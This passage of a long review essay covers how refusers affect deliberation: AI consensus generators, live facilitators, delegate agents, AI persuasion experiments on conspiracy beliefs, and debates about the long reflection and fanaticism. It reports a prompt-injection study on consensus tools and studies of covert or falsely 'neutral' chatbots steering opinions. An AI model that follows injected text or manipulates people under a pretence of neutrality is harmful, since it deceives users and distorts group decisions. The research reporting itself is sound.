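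All these methods rely on each account belonging to a different person. Someone with many accounts could make a small bloc look large, so platforms try to make accounts hard to create. Meta accepts only adult contributors whose accounts are in good standing and more than six months old, and requires a verified phone number or two-step login. In systems that summarize opinions, a participant can also write text meant to steer the language model instead of persuading people. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) found that such text could change the consensus statements of several small models, and that a combination of defences reduced its success to almost zero.

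### Facilitators in live discussions

Some AI systems join discussions as they happen. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide a real donation of $7,200 among charities. Each group held three five-minute text discussions. The larger of the two studies had 225 groups and compared having no facilitator with having a language model that summarized what people had written or one that asked questions when it detected a problem such as hasty agreement.

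Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Most groups already agreed closely after talking, with a typical score of about 91 out of 100 in the first round, which left little room to increase it. Groups that agreed more also had more influence over the donation, so a refuser would have had a strong incentive to cooperate. The results are therefore weak evidence of how facilitators would handle a bitter dispute.

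The facilitators changed what the groups decided. Groups with the question-asking model gave one charity, the Global Fund for Women, 5.5 percentage points less of the budget than groups without a facilitator, and groups with the summarizing model gave it 3.8 points less. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators often repeated unusual proposals and turned them into formal options. Suppose two members want to divide the money 40–30–30 and the third wants 90–5–5. A summary that lists both proposals side by side gives the third member's proposal as much prominence as the one the other two share, and if she refuses to compromise, she doesn't need to repeat it herself.

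Parisi and colleagues had not planned their studies around these shifts, so other researchers should check them. But the shift for the Global Fund for Women was so large that it was unlikely to be an accident, and it affected the actual payments. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made sure everyone was heard, although people's shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before. Organizers who rely on satisfaction surveys would probably miss both the shifts and the unequal participation.

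### Agents that stand in for people

Many of the Belgians who declined an invitation to a mini-public wanted to keep their weekends free. An AI agent could deliberate for people like them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website that tries this. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and then joins discussions on its own. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. The site uses the Schulze rule to pick the winner. If somebody adds a statement later, the site puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider, so absent users are counted as having ranked statements that neither they nor their agents have seen.

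By the time of the report, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for those written after an interview about the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions, and agents that users ran on other software did not write more varied ones. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have held more unusual views to begin with. Still, the simplest explanation is that agents fill gaps in their notes with whatever a language model would normally write.

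That is a serious fault in a system meant to represent people who disagree. An agent for the widow who promised to vote for the boiler might write a sensible paragraph about roofs, and her refusal would never be counted. Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had used the site's own agents ever revised an opinion. A correction changes what the agent writes in future but not its other past opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a position paper, argues instead for making it easier for people to take part themselves.

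Groups of only AI agents agree even more readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 human groups discussing a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the agent groups in one mode and 96 per cent in another that reasoned at length before answering.

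The agents agreed even when they had not found the solution. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, 99 per cent of the groups in the reasoning mode agreed, and 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao tested two families of models on a single puzzle, so the size of the gap between agents and people may not carry over to politics. But anyone who tests a mediator on simulated citizens should expect too few holdouts. They should also expect too few silent members, since about a fifth of the people in the original groups wrote nothing, while the agents almost always wrote something.

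### Agreement without deliberation

Several critics doubt that people who use such systems are deliberating at all. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that a process without human interaction cannot reasonably count as deliberation. In Sætra's view, people learn what others value through friction with one another, and the Habermas Machine risks becoming a "consensus machine" that finds wording everyone can accept without addressing the underlying conflict. Sætra also points out that the 2024 study did not measure whether participants came to respect one another more. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private.

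At a public talk in 2025, reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler, one of the method's designers, called it "minimally deliberative" and accepted that it loses emotional cues and personal bonds. But people may be franker in private, according to the 2026 paper. A system that can include thousands of people also gives a voice to many who would never be included in a face-to-face discussion. The designers want the system's statements to serve as proposals that people can reject, and see no need for them to express full agreement. A statement could record where the group agrees and disagrees, which would give the group an agenda for its next discussion.

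The critics are right that participants in the Habermas Machine don't answer each other, and this makes refusers harder to recognize. The California Supreme Court told judges to look at conduct, such as whether a juror responds to other people's points. In the Habermas Machine, a participant who has considered every argument and one who has read none of them can submit the same critique. Approval ratings are similarly limited, because an AI mediator can produce a popular statement that ignores a serious objection. The internet engineers' rule of rough consensus would not allow an objection to be ignored in this way.

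*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes letting participants trace each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, challenge clauses that misrepresent their views, and vote on the final text. To prevent obstruction, each person would get about three challenges per round, with up to two more for members of small groups. The extra challenges would help real minorities, but they would also help a small hostile bloc. The final vote would need a rule too, because if every participant had to approve the text, any one of them could block it, as a single deputy once could in the Polish Sejm.

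Participants in the 2024 study often moved towards a shared position after reading and criticizing the statements. This is the best evidence for the designers, because it means the process did more than find agreeable words. But the movement was modest, and when someone at the talk asked about deeply polarized questions such as Brexit, Tessler replied that opinions on the most entrenched issues had hardly shifted.

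## Using AI conversations to change fixed beliefs

The Habermas Machine barely shifted opinions on the most entrenched issues, but it was not designed to argue with people. Other researchers have used AI systems to argue with people one at a time, and have changed beliefs that many psychologists thought no short conversation could change. Whether this could help a group with refusers depends on how many of the people who seem unable to update their beliefs really are unable to.

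### Attitudes to evidence

Some people say openly that evidence should not change their minds. *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) reports three surveys, of 1,692 Americans in total, about eight statements such as "No one can talk me out of something I know is right". In the first survey, 19 per cent of 375 people scored at or below the middle of the scale, which the researchers read as resistance to evidence. In the second, half the sample answered the same questions and 43 per cent scored that low, compared with 20 per cent of the other half, whose questions said "opinions" instead of "beliefs".

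Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many people thought of religion when they read "beliefs". The second version also replaced the statement about being talked out of something with a milder one, so changing the noun may not explain the whole difference. Either way, people who would never reconsider their faith may well change their minds about practical matters, such as a boiler.

### Sacred values

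Other people refuse to treat one particular question as open. Psychologists say that these people are protecting a *sacred value*, which they will not trade for any material benefit. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the study, but 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and some 80 per cent of the refugees were moral absolutists, who ruled it out however much their people might gain.

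Each participant reacted to one of three versions of an imaginary peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the versions were:

- Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states.
- The same deal, and the United States pays Israel a billion dollars a year for 100 years.
- The same deal, and the Palestinians give up their right of return, which is sacred to them.

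People who merely disliked compromise became less angry and less supportive of violent opposition when offered such benefits. The absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence, even in experiments where the added benefit was a life free of war and terrorism. Their opposition softened when the other side gave up something it held sacred, although this did not make them think the deal was more likely to work. A symbolic concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students, and cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters among absolutist settlers.

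The deals were hypothetical, and a milder reaction to a deal is not a change of belief. Still, the absolutists paid attention to what the other side offered. One Hamas spokesman told an interviewer in 2006 that Israel should first apologize for 1948, and then the two sides could negotiate over the right of return. This complicates Stedman's advice to offer inducements to limited spoilers, because money can insult people who want recognition. *What Sustains Wars* likewise warns that programmes to buy off or punish committed extremists could backfire.

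Facts can similarly backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots gave 336 participants the same accurate facts about American defence spending, framed in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. Participants whose values clashed with the framing tended to move away from the chatbot's position.

### Arguing with conspiracy believers

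Conspiracy beliefs are hard to change with evidence because believers often have an explanation ready for anything that contradicts them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known test of whether conversations with an AI can change these beliefs. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. An AI system condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a version of GPT-4 that had been given their reasons and tried to answer them. Afterwards, they rated the statement again. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later.

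In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,290 Americans, varying one feature at a time to find out why it worked. Average belief was about 82 at the start.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
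| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI has instructions to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly weakened the effect. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so announcing the AI's aim may still weaken the effect somewhat. In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message, and 1.4 after a chat about something else, such as cats and dogs.

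These results suggest that believers responded to evidence that addressed their own reasons. But most remained believers. Of those who started above 50 and had the standard conversation, 16.5 per cent ended below 50 in the first experiment and 23 per cent in the second.

The people who seemed least likely to change their beliefs also changed them. Those who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview shifted by 8 points. Among people whose friends and family nearly all agreed with them, belief fell about 7 points further after the standard conversation than after an unrelated one. Costello and colleagues also looked at participants in the 2024 study who had later answered questions much like Pennycook's. The conversation had reduced belief by about 12 points even among those well below average in openness to evidence. These are averages, so some individuals may not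 have changed at all, but some people who say that evidence should not change their beliefs evidently do change them when they see it.

Other experiments support the basic finding. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found the effect even when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite people's awareness that they are talking to an AI. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about current events. But the first results, from two experiments in 2024, were unusually large, with effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). *Eight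 weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average of 0.45 across nine trials.

The effect is also smaller when people think the AI is against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Average agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The people who read this warning also wrote and argued more. Popper worried about leaders who forbid their followers to listen to argument. Such a leader could easily use a warning like this to weaken an AI's influence, though most of the effect remained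 after the warning.

### Expert persuaders and hidden persuasion

AI can also change opinions on policy, where evidence rarely settles the whole question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI models moved people about 14 points towards the position the models argued for. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

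The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters'. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. That could be enough to win a vote held soon after the conversations, but a constitution needs longer-lasting support.

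Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could persuade people without their noticing. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view. The single open conversation shifted support for a $1,500 monthly income by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though a broader index showed a small effect.

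Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, and those who did changed their views little. The covert group also rated their chatbot as more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it. The comparison between the covert and open conversations somewhat favours the open one, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, before it could fade.

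### Reflection before a group discussion

An AI can also prepare people for a discussion without arguing for anything. Li, Qian and colleagues tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, each participant spent seven minutes talking to an AI, answering similar questions alone in writing, or watching an unrelated video.

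The AI had instructions to stay strictly neutral. It helped people state their views, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason, without pressing them to change their minds. It kept its replies to two or three sentences and told anyone who asked for a fact to look it up.

Groups that had talked to the AI then had better discussions, as measured by the Discourse Quality Index. About 62 per cent of them scored above the median group in the video condition, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the AI had made no difference. Writing alone did not detectably improve discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. The AI helped only groups whose members had disagreed at the start, which is where organizers most need help.

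About 30 per cent of people changed their rating of the policy while reflecting with the AI, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, all three groups had moved by about the same amount in the same direction. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI made some of the rethinking happen earlier and did not systematically steer anyone.

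The gain in quality is less certain because the language model that guided the reflection also scored the discussions, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and had people check a sample of 108 messages. The index also does not measure sincerity, so seven minutes with the AI might help the owner who plans to sell in spring speak more movingly about the beam without being any more sincere.

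### From paid volunteers to committed refusers

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and lost nothing by changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not choose such a conversation may respond differently. The Belgians who declined to join a citizens' assembly might also decline to talk to a chatbot.

People with power or an identity at stake also have reasons to keep a belief whether or not it is true. *Why and When Beliefs Change* describes a change of belief as a transaction, in which people compare what the old and new beliefs would bring them. The benefits include good feelings and material gains, and evidence affects only those that depend on accuracy. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory in an anonymous survey can keep the friends who believe it, because those friends need never find out. Others cannot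 act on a change of mind, such as the members of Nepal's first Constituent Assembly who had to wait for their party leaders' instructions.

Modest persuasion could still matter under some decision rules. If 36 of 100 members oppose a text that needs 67 votes, conversations that won over one in six of them would let it pass with 70. One in six is about the share of believers who crossed the midpoint in the first *Just the Facts* experiment. If the text needs unanimity and three members are holding out, the chance that all three switch at that rate is only about one in 200, assuming they decide independently. Committed refusers would probably switch less often than paid volunteers, so both figures are optimistic. To find the real rate, researchers would have to offer these conversations to people such as party negotiators or boycott leaders, and count everyone who declines as unpersuaded.

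### Does persuasion corrupt deliberation?

Suppose the neighbours asked the widow to talk to an AI until she gave up on the boiler. They might get a unanimous vote, but critics could fairly say that they had worn her down. Participants in a deliberation are supposed to be open to persuasion, and an AI instructed to win an argument is not. In opinion models, such an AI is a stubborn agent, and it can talk to everybody at once. If it wins by making more claims than anyone can check, agreement shows little about which side had the better reasons. It might also talk the neighbour with the screwdriver out of a correct belief about the beam.

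Whoever writes the AI's instructions would then have great influence over the group. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people are not naturally better at resisting a misleading AI than an accurate one. Instructing the AI to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Such safeguards remove many false claims, but an AI can still mislead people by presenting only the true claims that favor one side.

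Defenders of these conversations can reply that deliberating neighbours also answer each other's reasons with evidence. That reply is persuasive only if the widow knows the AI's aim. Fortunately, disclosing the aim seems to reduce the effect only a little. Conspiracy believers who knew that the AI was meant to change their minds still moved by 9 points, and hiding the aim made Velez's chatbot almost no more persuasive.

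She must also be free to decline, or to stop halfway, without losing her vote or her place at the meeting. These terms protect refusers from unwanted persuasion, but they also mean the most determined refusers will never have the conversation.

Neutrality is the hardest safeguard to meet, because an AI can easily pretend to be neutral. The instructions quoted in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describe the chatbot as an ethics coach with a "neutral position", but also tell it to use questions and comparisons to push people's moral judgements in a particular direction without saying so. A participant might not be able to tell this chatbot from the one Li and colleagues designed, since both ask questions and neither appears to take sides.

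Outsiders therefore need to see an AI's instructions and check its results. They can compare the people who used it with a control group, as Li and colleagues did, and look for a consistent shift towards one side. Organizers should also offer the conversation to people in the majority, who may be just as reluctant to change their minds. In the building with the leaking roof, all nine households could talk to the AI before the meeting, and its instructions could be pinned up in the hall.

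## Deliberation about humanity's long-term future

Some philosophers worry about choices that humanity might get to make only once, such as redesigning human biology, settling other star systems, or giving power to AI systems far more capable than any person. Nine households that choose the wrong repair can choose again next year, but a mistake of this kind could lead to *lock-in*, fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. These philosophers therefore want humanity to work out what it values before it acts. Any such plan has to deal with people who do not want to reflect, or who are sure they already know the answer.

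### Three proposals for reflecting first

The philosopher Toby Ord describes three stages for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). The first is reaching "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. The second is the *long reflection*, when people work out what kind of future would be best. In the third, they set about creating it. Ord wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their goal before they take any step they might be unable to reverse, though he doesn't expect complete agreement. The rest of life would go on during the reflection, including science and the pursuit of justice. Ord suggests that the reflection could take centuries or more, and the philosopher William MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

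The long reflection would require everyone to wait before taking actions that could permanently shape humanity's future, but not everyone would have to take part in the deliberation. The Belgian mother who kept her weekends free for her children could ignore it. A group that set off now to settle another star system, or used AI to make its religion permanent, would defeat the plan even if it never argued against it, and somebody would have to stop them.

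In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls a full long reflection unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate. He also notes the paradox that people might have to lock in some institutions to keep the future open, much as Popper's tolerant society may have to restrain the intolerant. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, he proposes a less demanding goal called *viatopia*. *Why viatopia is important* quotes his definition, a state of the world in which society "can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* explains that this state would be temporary and that people would not need to know the best outcome in advance. MacAskill thinks it would probably have little risk of catastrophe, many flourishing moral views, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. People who don't want to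 reflect would only have to tolerate those who do and not seize enough power to end the process.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested in 2004 that an AI system work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then act where those wishes converged. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Weighing preferences this way protects minorities, but it could also let a determined minority block the rest if its determination survives the extrapolation.

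Coherent extrapolated volition requires nothing from people who refuse to reflect, because the AI estimates what each of them would want if they were better informed and had reflected. In the building with the leaking roof, the AI would estimate what the widow would want if she understood the state of the beam and had thought hard about her promise to her husband, and she could fairly complain that nobody had asked her.

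### Would a long reflection need a world government?

The economist Robin Hanson objects that irreversible change is normal. Small decisions about work, family and technology add up over decades until undoing them is impractical. If 0.5 per cent of a society's remaining original customs and institutions changed beyond recovery each year, hardly anyone would notice a single year's losses, but about 63 per cent of the originals would be gone after 200 years. To prevent this, a government would have to control ordinary life everywhere, which is much more intrusive than preventing a nuclear war.

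Hanson also fears that such a government would never end. People who grew up in an unchanging world might come to think it was right. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group that liked things as they were could block every proposal to end it just by withholding consent, like the Polish deputies who benefited from weak government. The long reflection would then cause the lock-in it was supposed to prevent.

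Ord answers that the world could probably reach existential security with only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone else. He shares the worry that a world state might become totalitarian or lock in bad values. He also wants caution about a few momentous steps, not a general halt to change. Hanson accepts that people might manage to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

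They therefore disagree mostly about whether anyone can tell the momentous steps from the ordinary ones. This looks feasible for settling other star systems, since launches are visible and rare. It looks much harder for AI, which reaches people through a long series of new products, none of which need seem irreversible. Another critic, Felix Stocker, asks whether humanity could become safe from catastrophe without making irreversible decisions, such as creating a powerful global authority. MacAskill concedes much of this in his paradox.

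### Who counts as a fanatic

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus and colleagues, 2026), a long essay on two online forums, accepts that a literal long reflection is probably unrealistic. Its main concern is that the people who take part in any such process, or in its successors, might include some who would ruin it. It defines *ideological fanaticism* by three traits:

- **Absolute certainty.** Fanatics believe that a book, leader or party cannot be wrong, so they treat doubt as a kind of wickedness.
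- **Hatred of an out-group.** They divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", which may include anyone who disagrees on a detail.
- **Readiness to use any means,** including extreme violence.

Each trait is a matter of degree, and the most dangerous people have all three. The widow may refuse to change her mind about the boiler, but she doesn't hate the neighbours who want a roof. Martin Luther King had radical moral convictions, yet he listened to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence.

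Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They estimate that 500 million to a billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity, hold fanatical views today. The estimate, which they acknowledge is very rough, relies mainly on surveys about support for religious or political violence. Someone who tells an interviewer that such violence is sometimes justified may not feel a fanatic's hatred and may never act on that opinion.

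### Would fanatics change their minds on reflection?

People who hold terrible values because of false beliefs might give them up if they learned the truth. Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would work for many fanatics, who seem to want confirmation of their beliefs more than the truth. Someone who believes his views come from a perfect revelation sees no need to improve them. The person he wishes he were may be more devout and zealous than he is, but no more thoughtful.

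They illustrate this with an imaginary theocratic leader who obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a career of torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. The AI might conclude that he would rather have the world changed to match his beliefs.

In such a case, the result of Yudkowsky's formula can depend on which of its two parts the AI applies first. Consider a man who hates unbelievers because of a prophecy about a certain year. If the AI first works out what he would think if he knew more, he learns that the prophecy is false and may stop hating them. But if it starts with who he wishes he were, that may be a man who never lets facts count against a prophecy, and the extra knowledge then changes nothing. Whoever designs the procedure would have to choose the order, and neither order is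 neutral between the fanatic and his critics.

Yudkowsky once argued that terrorists would need some humility to build a safe superintelligence, and so might see that they should include everyone's wishes. Althaus and colleagues reply that terrorists could steal the technology without acquiring the humility. Still, Althaus and colleagues see some hope in telling fanatics that if their beliefs are right, more knowledge can only vindicate those beliefs.

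The experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which conspiracy believers talked to an AI, give some further grounds for hope, but none of those believers had built a life or a government on their theory. Althaus and colleagues also overstate one finding when they write that about 20 per cent of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should depend on evidence. That figure comes from the first survey by Pennycook and colleagues, which covered only Americans.

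### The survey on eternal punishment

Althaus and colleagues worry most about fanatics who would use advanced AI to make their enemies suffer. To find out how common such wishes are, they surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of 1,084. They excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, or badly contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 80 per cent of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60 per cent deserves unbearable pain forever.

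Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with a statement in favour of eternal punishment, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. The table shows how many did so for each of three such statements.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
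|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it for evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These alarming numbers are much less reliable than they look. The analysis kept only 35 per cent of the people surveyed, and only 13 per cent in Pakistan. Even there, many of those who remained contradicted themselves. While 51 per cent wanted to create hell, only 25 per cent also chose "forever", and 10.5 per cent also named at least 1 per cent of humanity. Althaus and colleagues suspect that some people read quickly and were only expressing their dislike of evil. A more strictly screened sample of 748 people was somewhat less punitive.

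The respondents also came from online panels that do not represent their countries, and translation may have altered the questions. British and American respondents came largely from a different panel than the others, so some of the difference between countries may be due to the panels. If the six countries had contributed equally, each would have had about 180 people, and a result of 12 per cent in one country would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

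People who wanted to create hell were more likely to agree with several statements about fanaticism, but the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.37, so many people who approved of eternal punishment showed few other signs of fanaticism. Most would presumably never harm anyone, and religious believers generally leave hell to God, so the survey is weak evidence about what people would do. It does suggest that planners should not assume that everyone in a worldwide deliberation will reject extreme cruelty, particularly if a powerful AI could one day easily act on such opinions.

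### Moral trade

People who never agree about values may still be able to make a deal. Ord calls this *moral trade*, an exchange that leaves each side better off by its own moral standards. Someone who cares most about animals might give money to a charity for the poor if a friend who cares most about poverty stops eating meat. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such trades could preserve much of the future's value even if few people hold the best moral view. The gains are largest when values are *resource-compatible*, meaning the same resources can satisfy both sides at once.

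Suppose two groups share 100 empty star systems. One cares only about how happy the inhabitants will be, and the other only about how wise. If each group takes half the systems and develops them its own way, it gets 50 systems' worth of what it values. If they instead fill all 100 with societies that are 90 per cent as happy and 90 per cent as wise as possible, each gets 90 systems' worth. The joint plan is better for both whenever it gives each group more than half of what it could achieve with all 100 systems to itself. With ten equal groups, the plan would need to give each only more than a tenth, though each society would then have to serve ten sets of values.

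Now suppose that one group wants societies full of music and the other wants nobody anywhere to play any. If they divide the systems equally, the musicians get 50 systems' worth of what they value, but the other group gets nothing it values, because there is still music in 50 systems. Giving that group 99 systems doesn't help, since the musicians would play in the last one. It would be satisfied only if the musicians got nothing. If it objected only to music in its own systems, an equal division would work well.

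The groups could toss a coin for all 100 systems, which would give each group an even chance of getting everything it wants. But people who are certain they are right might refuse to gamble or to accept a loss.

Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics often have demands like the second group's and regard compromise as betrayal. Nazi ideology, for instance, required the elimination of Jews, so no shared society could satisfy both Nazis and Jews. But Althaus and colleagues go too far if they mean that fanatics never trade. Even the moral absolutists in the study by Ginges and colleagues softened when the other side made a concession on something it held sacred. Most groups also care about more than one thing. The musicians, for example, might accept silence on some planets in return for help with medicine.

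Trade also creates an incentive to make threats. A group could threaten to fill its systems with suffering unless others make concessions. MacAskill has pointed out that agents might even change their own preferences, for example by coming to value suffering, so that others have to offer them more. A deal made under such a threat may leave everyone except the threatener worse off than if no one had bargained.

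### Can liberal worldviews be fanatical too?

Readers of the essay disputed whether fanaticism was the right target. One argued that the Mongols killed on a vast scale without much ideology, so curing fanaticism might prevent another Hitler but not another Genghis Khan. This reader saw unequal power as the danger, because even a benevolent ruler's values may change. An author replied that conquerors who aren't fanatics would be open to trade and would have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. That is a fair point about the very worst outcomes, but such conquerors could still harm people they find inconvenient.

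An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology objected that confident worldviews that seem rational and universal can be dangerous too. Between 500,000 and a million people died in Indonesia's anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, which the United States encouraged and supported in the name of defending freedom. An author agreed that the massacres were among the worst atrocities of the century, but blamed fanatical anti-communism. The author argued that Western governments had violated liberal principles, and that liberal societies have a free press, courts and elections to correct such failures. Another reader replied that Marxists often excuse communist crimes the same way, by saying that the leaders failed to live up to their principles.

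The author's reply is consistent, since the definition depends on three traits and not on a particular creed. But it concedes that citizens of liberal democracies can be fanatics, in which case a society's official values are a poor guide to whom it should trust. The definition also makes the historical argument less impressive. One of the three traits is readiness to use extreme violence, and people who organize mass killings will nearly always have that. (The argument is not completely circular, because two of the ten atrocities on the list, the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, were not mainly fanatical.)

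Concern for the long-term future could itself produce fanatics. If trillions of future lives depend on what people do now, a person certain of the right plan might think almost any act is justified. The authors share this worry. Another reader asked who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical. Thailand's ban on the Move Forward party shows why it matters who decides. The reader proposed holding powerful people accountable instead of judging their beliefs.

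### Four ways to include people who refuse

Designers of a worldwide deliberation could give everyone an equal voice, with or without limits on what they may decide. They could also let dissenters live apart, or divide the large questions into small, reversible decisions. The table compares how two kinds of people who reject the deliberation could respond to each option.

| Proposal | A refuser with only a vote | A refuser with an army or advanced AI |
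|---|---|---|
| Equal voice for all | Can bargain, or block if the rule is strict | Can ignore the result |
| Equal voice with limits on outcomes | Can bargain, but not over forbidden outcomes | Can break the limits unless others enforce them |
| Separate domains | Can leave and live by their own rules | Can arm their domain and mistreat the people in it |
| Small reversible decisions | Can lose and try again | Can take an irreversible step alone |

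Giving every living person an equal voice is simple and fair, and a wide range of views may help people notice mistakes. If fanatics are a tenth of humanity, they will lose most votes, but when everyone else is divided 48 to 42, they can demand concessions from both sides in return for their support. Requiring a larger majority makes it harder for them to help pass something terrible but easier for them to block something good. If a proposal needs 67 votes in 100 and ten people always vote no, 67 of the other 90, or about 74 per cent, must vote yes.

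Under the second proposal, people could vote on everything except a short list of forbidden outcomes. Althaus and colleagues suggest a charter whose most important rule would forbid anyone to deliberately inflict extreme, involuntary suffering on any being that can feel. Believers in eternal punishment could then speak and vote, but nobody would be allowed to carry out that punishment. This rule has the same advantages as the permanent clauses of Germany's constitution, but it would be locked in before the reflection began. A ban on torture seems worth locking in that early, though a longer list of bans might not be.

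Separate domains suit people who mainly want others to leave them alone. In 2018 MacAskill suggested dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade, though he now seems less optimistic about such schemes. A domain would not satisfy the group that wants silence everywhere. It could also trap people who never chose it, such as children born there, dissenters whom rulers prevent from leaving, and perhaps conscious digital minds. Althaus and colleagues warn that fanatics with just 1 per cent of the reachable universe could cause enormous suffering. Separate domains therefore need at least a right to leave, some limits on what rulers may do, and someone outside who can enforce both.

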